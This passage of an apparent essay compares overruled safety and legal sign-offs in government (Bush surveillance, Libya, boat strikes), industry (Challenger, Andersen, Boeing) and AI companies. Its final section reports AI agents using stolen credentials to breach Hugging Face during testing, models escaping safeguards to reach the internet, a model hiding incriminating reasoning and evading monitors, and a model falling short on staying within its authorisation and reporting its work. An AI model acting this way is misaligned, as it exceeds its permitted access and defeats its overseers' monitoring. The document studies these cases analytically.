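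Everything else continued, partly under narrower limits. Ashcroft returned to work on 31 March and certified the next authorisation on 5 May. The next day Goldsmith and Philbin completed a 108-page opinion. It argued mainly that Congress had permitted the surveillance in September 2001 when it authorised military force against those responsible for the attacks. Over the next three years the government moved each type of collection from the President's authority to the FISA court's. The table follows the classified version of the joint report by the same inspectors general (2009), which the government released in 2015.

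| Type of collection | After March 2004 | Later legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Internet metadata in bulk | Stopped on 26 March | FISA court order, July 2004 |
| Telephone metadata in bulk | Continued on the President's authority | FISA court order, May 2006 |
| Content of international communications | Continued on the President's authority | FISA court orders, January 2007; new legislation, August 2007 and July 2008 |

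The activity over which the Justice Department's leaders had nearly resigned therefore resumed within four months, with the approval of Judge Kollar-Kotelly. She attached conditions, such as a log of each time analysts used the data. The court soon found that the NSA had "violated its own proposed limitations", but let the collection continue. In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had also been searching the telephone records in ways the judges had not allowed, and required the agency to seek permission for most individual searches.

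The court could also refuse. In April 2007 Judge Roger Vinson rejected the government's plan to let NSA officials, instead of judges, decide which foreign telephone numbers and addresses to monitor. The government could not overrule him, and changing the legal standard required a public vote in Congress. It accepted a narrower order and asked Congress to change the law, which Congress did that August. In 2008 Congress granted broader powers to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the publicly acknowledged part of his programme.

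There is little evidence that refusing to certify the programme would have cost lives, though Comey's critics at the White House believed it would and their concern deserves weight. FBI analysts studied a sample of the leads they had received from the programme between 2001 and 2005 and found that 1.2 per cent had contributed significantly to identifying terrorists or terrorist activity in the country. A second study, of leads from August 2004 to January 2006, found none that had. Mueller still considered the programme useful and objected to judging it by its "percentage of hits".

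### Libya, 2011

President Barack Obama faced a milder disagreement over the bombing of Libya. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw US forces from "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. The deadline for Libya passed on 20 May 2011 without authorisation from Congress.

That June, Charlie Savage reported in the *New York Times* that Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, thought the American operations amounted to hostilities, which would have required Obama to end them or scale them back. The White House Counsel, Robert Bauer, and the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, thought they did not, and Obama agreed. Koh defended this view before a Senate committee, pointing out that there were no American ground troops or casualties, that the risk of escalation was low and that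 US forces were mostly supporting allies. American forces took part until the NATO operation ended in October.

OLC would normally have gathered the agencies' views and then issued an answer, which the executive branch follows unless the President overrules it. Instead, the White House asked several lawyers for their opinions and Obama chose among them, so there was no formal refusal for him to override. A president who can choose among several lawyers will usually find one who approves. Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had served in Obama's White House, worried in the *Harvard Law Review Forum* that bypassing the office in this way could weaken it.

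Nobody resigned, and Obama's position on Libya was at least defensible, since the War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". He also acted openly. The House of Representatives rejected a resolution authorising the operation and, on the same day, a bill to cut off much of its funding.

### The boat strikes and the dismissed military lawyers

On 21 February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The lawyers under them advise commanders on whether operations are lawful, and they review new weapons, including those that use AI. According to the Associated Press, Hegseth said he did not want these officers to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Congress had forbidden Defense Department officials to interfere with the independent legal advice of these three officers,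 but the rule did not stop an administration from replacing them.

In September 2025, US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean, killing people whom the administration accused of smuggling drugs. NBC News reported that November that the senior military lawyer at Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the operation, had objected in August. The lawyer reportedly feared that the strikes could amount to unlawful killings and expose service members to prosecution. More senior officials, including some at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, overruled the objection. The Pentagon denied that any lawyer who knew about the operations had raised such concerns.

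This account rests on anonymous sources and an official has flatly contradicted it, so it is much weaker evidence than the inspectors' reports on 2004, when OLC's lawyers refused and the White House looked for another signature. If the account is right, OLC's role was reversed in 2025, because it supplied the approval that outranked a refusal from closer to the operation. OLC opinions can make it harder to prosecute people who relied on them, which gives officers a strong reason to accept one even if their own lawyer disagrees.

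No public evidence shows that the February dismissals affected the legal advice on the boats. The Southern Command lawyer reportedly objected six months later, so the dismissals had not silenced every lawyer. Any effect on lawyers who kept quiet would be very hard to detect.

### Who should have the last word

The simplest defence of all these decisions is that the American constitution gives executive power to an elected president, and voters can remove a president but not a government lawyer. On this view, lawyers are advisers who may be wrong or too cautious, and one who could block a decision would be governing without a mandate. Glenn Sulmasy and John Yoo made a version of this argument in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* (2007), which treated military lawyers' resistance to the Bush administration's policies as a threat to civilian control. In February 2025, President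 Donald Trump wrote the principle into an executive order that forbids executive branch employees to present a legal position as that of the United States if it contradicts the President or the Attorney General.

The defence is fairly strong for Libya, where the law was unclear and the public knew what Obama had decided. It is weaker for Bush. Voters could not judge the surveillance programme at the 2004 election because the *New York Times* did not reveal it until December 2005. Authority to choose a policy is also different from authority to set aside an act of Congress, whose members are also elected. The defence justifies overruling a lawyer, but not withholding the facts from one or seeking a signature from a man in intensive care. A company's chief executive can use only part of it, because the public did not choose the chief executive, though shareholders and directors may have.

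In the best-known reply, *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), the law professor Neal Katyal argued that Congress had largely stopped checking presidents, so the executive branch needed internal checks. The proposals included agencies with overlapping responsibilities, mandatory review by more than one of them, job protection for civil servants, reports to Congress, and an impartial official to settle disputes between agencies. Under such a system, the NSA's lawyers would have read Yoo's opinions in 2001 and might well have noticed that the opinions misdescribed the NSA's work.

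Supporters of a strong presidency object that officials whom the President cannot direct would have power without accountability. Other critics doubt that internal checks are enough. Bruce Ackerman, in *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010), argued that a president's appointed lawyers will tend to approve what the president wants, and proposed a tribunal of judges with fixed terms to decide legal questions for the executive. Morrison replied that Ackerman underrated OLC's traditions and its record of refusing approval. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), argued that politics and public opinion restrain modern presidents far more than law does.

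Bush's fear of mass resignations fits Posner and Vermeule's account. But the officials threatened to resign because they thought the programme broke the law, so the political threat depended on a legal judgement. In a 2009 article on how internal and external checks depend on each other, Gillian Metzger argued that internal checks work best with support from Congress and the courts. This describes March 2004 rather well, since Comey could point to a statute and a judge was prepared to act on the absence of the Attorney General's signature.

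## Safety and audit sign-offs reversed in industry

The Justice Department's lawyers were still refusing to sign off when President Bush went ahead in March 2004. In industry, those who refused have sometimes reversed their decision. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching the shuttle Challenger in cold weather. It then asked for a few minutes to reconsider, and about half an hour later it recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart the next day, killing its crew of seven.

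### Challenger: a refusal withdrawn overnight

The official inquiry was the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. It traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster, where seals meant to hold back hot gas failed.

The seals were rubber O-rings. Since December 1982 NASA had classed them as parts with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after one flight came back with bad seal damage in a booster, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar that someone had to lift before each later flight. He then waived it himself for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for launching Challenger did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

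Each contractor certified in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready for the flight, and NASA managers then endorsed the certificates at successively higher levels. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programmes, signed for the boosters on 9 January. The paperwork from these reviews was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problems.

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah worried that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint quickly. At about 8.45 pm Florida time, they joined a conference call with NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. That flight had the worst leak of hot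 gas past a seal.

The engineers acknowledged that their evidence was incomplete. Roger Boisjoly, who presented much of it, could not quantify the danger. When someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight launched at 75°F (24°C), he answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse.

Kilminster told NASA he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch over its objection. Mulloy disputed the analysis and, by some accounts, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. He later agreed he might have used some of those words, but said people had taken them out of context. After Hardy and Mulloy responded, Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line.

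About ten engineers took part in the private discussion with four managers. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of soot from earlier flights. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then decided among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch, which he signed and faxed at Hardy's request. Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed.

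Lund later told the Rogers Commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol was used to defending its readiness to fly, but that night, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and it could not. A certifier who would refuse to sign when a launch must be shown to be safe will probably sign, on the same data, when refusing requires proof that it is dangerous.

The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that Marshall had not passed the news on. At about 11.30 that night Mulloy and his superior telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to discuss bad weather for the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy reasoned that the matter had been resolved at his level and that no written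 launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints. The next morning an inspection crew measured about 8°F (−13°C) on part of the right-hand booster and did not report it, because no rule covered surface temperature either.

The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts. Several of them testified that they would not have, although people say such things more readily after an accident. William Lucas, Marshall's director, did learn at about 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F. He did not pass this on, because he had also seen the fax with Kilminster's signature and considered the matter settled.

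A second contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that morning that it could not assure a safe flight because there was ice on the launch pad. The president of Rockwell's shuttle division later testified that this meant the launch was unsafe, but the NASA managers at the meeting did not take it as a refusal. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, though it also criticised NASA for seeming to require proof of danger. The ice did not cause the accident, but NASA could easily have prevented the confusion by requiring each contractor to answer "go" or "no go".

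A formal veto for Thiokol would have changed little. Hardy was already treating its refusal as binding, which was why NASA's managers needed Thiokol to change its answer. A written temperature limit might not have been enough either, since Mulloy could have waived it as he had waived the constraint six times. A more useful rule would have sent any withdrawn refusal, and any waiver, to the officials who approve the launch, with the original reasons attached. Mulloy spoke to one of them by telephone within half an hour. Lund's role also needed to change, because he was supposed to judge the engineering while sharing in a commercial decision. NASA later created a technical authority separate from its programme managers.

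### Andersen: experts whom the client's auditors could overrule

Arthur Andersen let a refusal stand but reassigned the person who had made it. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, an energy trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Its internal reviewer, the Professional Standards Group, had specialists who advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions. The partners who handled Enron's audit were in much the same position as a deploying unit, because they had a large client to keep.

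Carl Bass, a partner in the group, began objecting to Enron's accounting in 1999. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*, his emails raised concerns about partnerships that Enron kept off its books. They also covered an entity Enron had set up to offer video on demand with Blockbuster, the video rental chain. Bass questioned the $50 million gain that Enron wanted to report from the deal in 2000.

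Enron's executives complained about Bass, and in 2001 Andersen reassigned him. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes an Andersen executive's handwritten note: "Client sees need to replace Carl." Accounts of the reassignment differ. Fox News reported that he lost his role in monitoring Enron, while the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, later wrote that he was removed from the group altogether. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce released the emails and notes. It had called the group's managing director as a witness at a January 2002 hearing, *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel*.

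Under Andersen's rules, the group's review was only advisory. *BusinessWeek* reported in August 2002 that Andersen was the only one of the five big firms that let the partners closest to a client overrule its experts.

Andersen would have benefited from its rivals' binding rule, since the Enron team would have had to persuade Bass or give up. But the rivals had accounting scandals too. Xerox, audited by KPMG, and HealthSouth, audited by Ernst & Young, both misstated their accounts on a large scale. A binding rule would also have given Enron a stronger reason to want a different expert. Enron complained about Bass even though Andersen's partners could already overrule him, perhaps because his objections were awkward to have on file.

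Andersen would therefore have needed both a binding rule and a ban on moving a reviewer at a client's request unless somebody with no stake in that client's fees agreed. More expertise would not have helped, because Bass had already found the problems. More distance from Enron would not have been enough by itself, because Andersen was a separate company but Enron still paid it.

Bass had objected, but the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint* later named him and six other people as respondents. The action stunned some experts, according to the Press Herald. Whatever the merits of the board's case, it complicates the theory that a professional licence encourages people to refuse, because an expert who objects, loses the argument and stays at the firm may still have to answer for the result.

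### Boeing: employees who certified for the regulator

Boeing worked under delegated certification, in which manufacturers' employees do much of the testing and certifying on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must approve every new aircraft design in the United States, but it has too few engineers to check everything. At the time, it called these employees authorised representatives. The FAA is supposed to review their work according to risk and handle the most critical items itself.

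The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft later crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know it existed.

The fullest official account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it in a prosecutorial tone, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and quotes many of them.

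Under the older system of delegation, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, and each of them dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The FAA created a new system in 2005 and fully introduced it by 2009. Under the new system, Boeing chose and managed its own roughly 1,500 representatives, who generally communicated with the FAA through Boeing's managers. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including about two dozen engineers. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

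The case for delegating was reasonable. Manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft better than anyone else, and aviation authorities in other countries use similar arrangements. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argues that this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

The committee documented four matters that Boeing's representatives knew about but, as far as it could tell, did not report to the FAA.

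| When | What representatives knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan |
| 2015–2018 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic" | Boeing kept its assumptions about how fast pilots would react |
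| 2016 | A representative doubted that pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Boeing found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments |
| 2017 | A cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft | Boeing went on delivering aircraft with the fault |

Boeing disputed the committee's reading of the first item. Its lawyer wrote that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee answered that the same record limited the name to internal use. The simulator result in the second item was important because federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Yet no rule required the representatives to report it, and the committee concedes that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules.

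The third item is the most instructive because the representative did raise a concern. Colleagues asked whether the design violated a requirement, and dropped the concern once they decided it did not. In December 2015 a representative had also asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

Poor communication between the FAA's own offices made things worse. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash, although FAA test pilots in another office knew about it.

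The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts. At least six specialists refused to endorse Boeing's approach to protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cable from fragments of a broken engine. A safety review panel also recommended against it, but senior managers allowed the design. In an earlier case, an FAA engineer proposed a steel container for the Boeing 787's lithium batteries. Managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who accepted the batteries without one. The FAA grounded the aircraft after two battery incidents in January 2013, and then required a steel container.

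In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

A draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2020 found similar worries inside the regulator. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Across the wider organisation, 43 per cent thought the FAA delegated inappropriately. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff answered, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer. Still, 69 per cent of respondents said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns, though many seem not to have expected much to come of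 it.

A duty to report safety concerns to the FAA, and a direct way to do so, would probably have helped most. The duty would have needed to cover doubts about the design as well as breaches of the rules, or the test pilot's result would still have stayed at Boeing. The power to refuse sign-off helped less, because representatives worked under the company's managers and saw no broken requirement. Promises of impartiality had also proved weak. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing agreed that the two people in charge of its representatives would not advocate for the company, but the survey that found undue pressure came ten months later.

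### What changed at Boeing and the FAA

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It gave the FAA a say in who may serve as a representative, made it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with representatives' work, and protected representatives' direct contact with the agency. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind critical features before it delegates findings on those features. These are sensible responses to the MCAS record, but they would have done less about the rudder cable, where FAA managers overruled their own specialists, who knew the facts.

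The act also required outside experts to examine manufacturers' safety culture and their delegated certification. Their report appeared in February 2024, a few weeks after a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. The experts found that Boeing had reorganised its representatives, which left fewer opportunities for interference. The representatives were still not fully independent, because supervisors could retaliate through their salaries and layoff rankings.

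The FAA has also taken back some certification work from Boeing. Each new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it granted a three-year renewal of Boeing's general authority to certify on its behalf. That September it also returned part of the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the two models, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks.

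Having the FAA and Boeing issue airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks is clever because the FAA can compare the aircraft Boeing passes with those it inspects itself. But these inspections catch mistakes in building an aircraft, and the MCAS failure was in approving the design. An inspector could have confirmed that every 737 MAX matched the approved design without catching that failure.

### Refusals that held

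All three cases are well documented because they ended in disaster. Refusals that leaders accept rarely lead to inquiries, so the public record makes internal certification look worse than it is. Suppose certifiers in an industry refuse to sign off 1,000 times. Leaders accept 900 of the refusals and overrule 100, and five of the overruled cases end in disaster. Each disaster leads to an inquiry that finds an ignored warning, so someone who read only the inquiries would think that refusals never work, even though leaders accepted 90% of them.

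That reader would also miss the 95 cases in which leaders overruled a refusal and nothing went wrong. The leaders were right in some of these cases and lucky in others, and it is hard to tell which at the time. Shuttles kept returning safely with damaged seals before 1986, and each safe return must have made the next waiver easier to sign. The Rogers Commission found that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the problem as an acceptable risk.

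Inquiries therefore help explain how a sign-off can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. They also overrepresent objectors who were right, since groundless warnings do not lead to hearings.

The Rogers Commission briefly recorded one refusal to launch that was not reversed. NASA had planned to launch Challenger on 27 January, the day before the accident, but called the launch off at 12.36 p.m. because of high crosswinds. Nobody seems to have asked for proof that the wind would cause a crash, probably because NASA had written limits for wind but none for the temperature of the joints.

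## What has happened to internal safety reviews at AI companies

Outsiders know about safety reviews at AI companies mostly from journalists, court testimony and the companies' own posts. This evidence is patchier than that available to the Challenger inquiry, which could examine the fax in which Thiokol recommended the launch and question the people who sent it. Much of what outsiders know concerns OpenAI, where more people have talked. The earliest well-known case involves the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee through which OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, reviewed new models before release.

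### The Deployment Safety Board

Before the public release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, Microsoft tested it in India without the safety board's approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors. This comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi, who is openly hostile to Altman, writes that Altman "allowed" the test, but the summary does not support that word.

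In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman may have been careless or misinformed, and Hagey's account relies on insiders, some of whom had fallen out with Altman. Either way, the directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what the safety board had decided about his own products, so they could have objected to the other two enhancements only if they had known that approval was missing.

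A third incident came out in court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its rival xAI, had sued OpenAI over its change from a non-profit to a for-profit. On 6 May 2026 the jury in Oakland, California, watched recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

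Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer. She testified that Kwon's account did not match Altman's, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026). After checking with him, she sent the model through review. Windows Central, which also drew on the Journal's reporting, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and describes a screenshot, apparently from Murati's Slack messages, in which Altman made the claim.

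This is fairly strong evidence, because Murati testified under oath about a conversation she took part in, and there seems to be a written record from the time. But she now runs a competing company, although she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman could also have misunderstood his lawyer.

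Altman's reported answers in court were general. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he said "I believe so" when asked if he was completely trustworthy. He also said he was sure there had been times in his life when he did not tell the truth, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes his testimony that he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". No public answer from him about the legal department's supposed clearance has come to light. The verdict did not settle the matter, because the jury rejected Musk's claims for being filed too late, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

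Murati exposed the discrepancy by asking the lawyer one question. She was senior enough to ask it, and to send the model to review despite what Altman, the chief executive, had said. A junior engineer who heard the same thing from him would probably have gone ahead without the review.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave staff almost no explanation, partly to protect Murati as a source, by thezvi's account. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave, which brought Altman back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him later left. A board has much less power to dismiss a chief executive if the staff would leave too. In March 2004, by contrast, the threat of mass resignations had helped the lawyers who refused to certify President Bush's surveillance programme.

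### Testers' doubts in April 2025

OpenAI has documented a case in which it released a model update despite a warning. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made the chatbot flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Some expert testers had told the company before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it, and soon published an account in which it called the launch decision a mistake.

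Nobody is known to have formally refused this update. The testers were in much the same position as Roger Boisjoly at Thiokol, who could see a problem with the O-rings but could not quantify it. OpenAI promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the numbers looked good. That is sensible, because a reviewer who is allowed to object only when a test has failed will miss problems that nobody thought to test for.

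### OpenAI in 2026: warnings, a breach and a reorganisation

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next carries its report. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said no additional security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster".

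Months after those emails, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment. The company disclosed in July that a group of its AI agents had used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to Scripps News. The Times counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach organisations, or misbehaved in other ways, without instructions to do so.

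The two employees are not known to have had any power to withhold approval, and nobody has shown that the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the breach. The episode therefore doesn't establish that executives overruled a safety refusal, or that doing so led to the breach. It does show a gap in coverage, because the models did the damage during testing, and a certification required only before public release would have come too late.

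In the same month, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the safety systems team for two years, left, and Saachi Jain became its interim leader.

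The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. Its former head, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to work on AI that improves itself. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the team had been disbanded, in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks, but they disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists.

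### Should safety staff sit inside research teams?

OpenAI has moved safety work into research before. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and in May 2024 it dissolved the team. OpenAI said then that it preferred to have those researchers in its wider research division rather than in a separate group. The Information argued that critics had good reason to be sceptical, partly because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. Two smaller teams with related duties, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, closed in October 2024 and February 2026.

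Chen's case for the 2026 merger was that safety staff would have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a good argument, because a reviewer who first sees a model a week before launch can do little except approve it or cause an expensive delay, whereas someone in the research team can change how the company trains it. The Next Web adds that colleagues can end up sending warnings to a separate team and then forgetting them, and that the team's members may be too far from the models to assess them well.

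Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a launch. If the same executive is responsible for progress and for safety, a conflict between the two may never reach anyone else. Splitting the work by subject also means nobody has to look at all of a model's risks together. Boeing's experience gives the critics some support. Its representatives were close to the engineering and knew about serious problems with the 737 MAX, but they worked under Boeing's managers and did not pursue them.

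The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. Making a model safer is engineering work, and the people who do it should be close to those training the model. Certifying the model means judging that work, and someone who spent six months building the safeguards will find it hard to declare them inadequate. A company could move nearly all its safety researchers into research and still keep a small group of certifiers outside. OpenAI still has its Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company, so the merger did not abolish separate review. But if the people who write the group's reports all answer to the head of research, its review is less independent.

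OpenAI slowed one model and withheld another after the merger, which counts somewhat against the critics. But both decisions came in the months after the Hugging Face breach, when legislators and reporters were watching closely, so decisions made under less scrutiny would be a better test.

### Astra: slowed, released, then a successor withheld

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

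OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. The pause restricted internal deployment, which many AI companies' rules barely mention. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so it is unclear whether a reviewer stopped something that executives wanted or the executives themselves chose to slow down.

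On 3 September, 27 days after that announcement, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and confirmed that it was Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the new protections, including encryption, monitoring of everything the model does during internal work, and an alignment test that the model must pass before staff may use it. Astra also behaved better than its predecessor in some respects, receiving about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

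Astra was harder to supervise in one respect. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes could. OpenAI disclosed all this and judged the release acceptable overall. The overview omits the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI followed or overrode it when releasing Astra.

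That autumn OpenAI revealed that its newest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. Staff reviewed earlier activity and found other cases that nobody had noticed. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and the following Monday it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also said that a model that is stricter about its limits may give up too easily when a task gets difficult, a problem on which GPT-6.1 Astra had improved.

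This is the clearest recent example of an AI company withholding a finished model after its safety staff judged it inadequate. A named official gave specific reasons, and the standard required more than avoiding catastrophe. But there is no evidence that Altman or anyone else wanted to release the model anyway. A refusal that the chief executive agrees with is useful, because somebody has to notice the problem, but it doesn't show what would happen if the chief executive disagreed.

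### The October dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October, its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to the full statement, which Financial Express reproduces, the investigation also uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out.

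The researchers published a letter to the company's directors and safety committees denying that they had broken its rules. Each has given a different account of what happened.

Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang was told she had accessed an executive's email inbox. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she told the executive straight away when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept directors and executives informed. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety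 ahead of its short-term interests.

The three also deny leaking information to a news outlet about models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises their letter, which asks the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, preserve monitoring of its models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed about monitoring and was finalising contracts with assessors.

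Several important facts are not established:

- OpenAI has not disclosed what the further breach of trust was.
- It is unclear whether the three broke a written rule that the company applied to everyone, or misjudged informal norms that were changing during an emergency.
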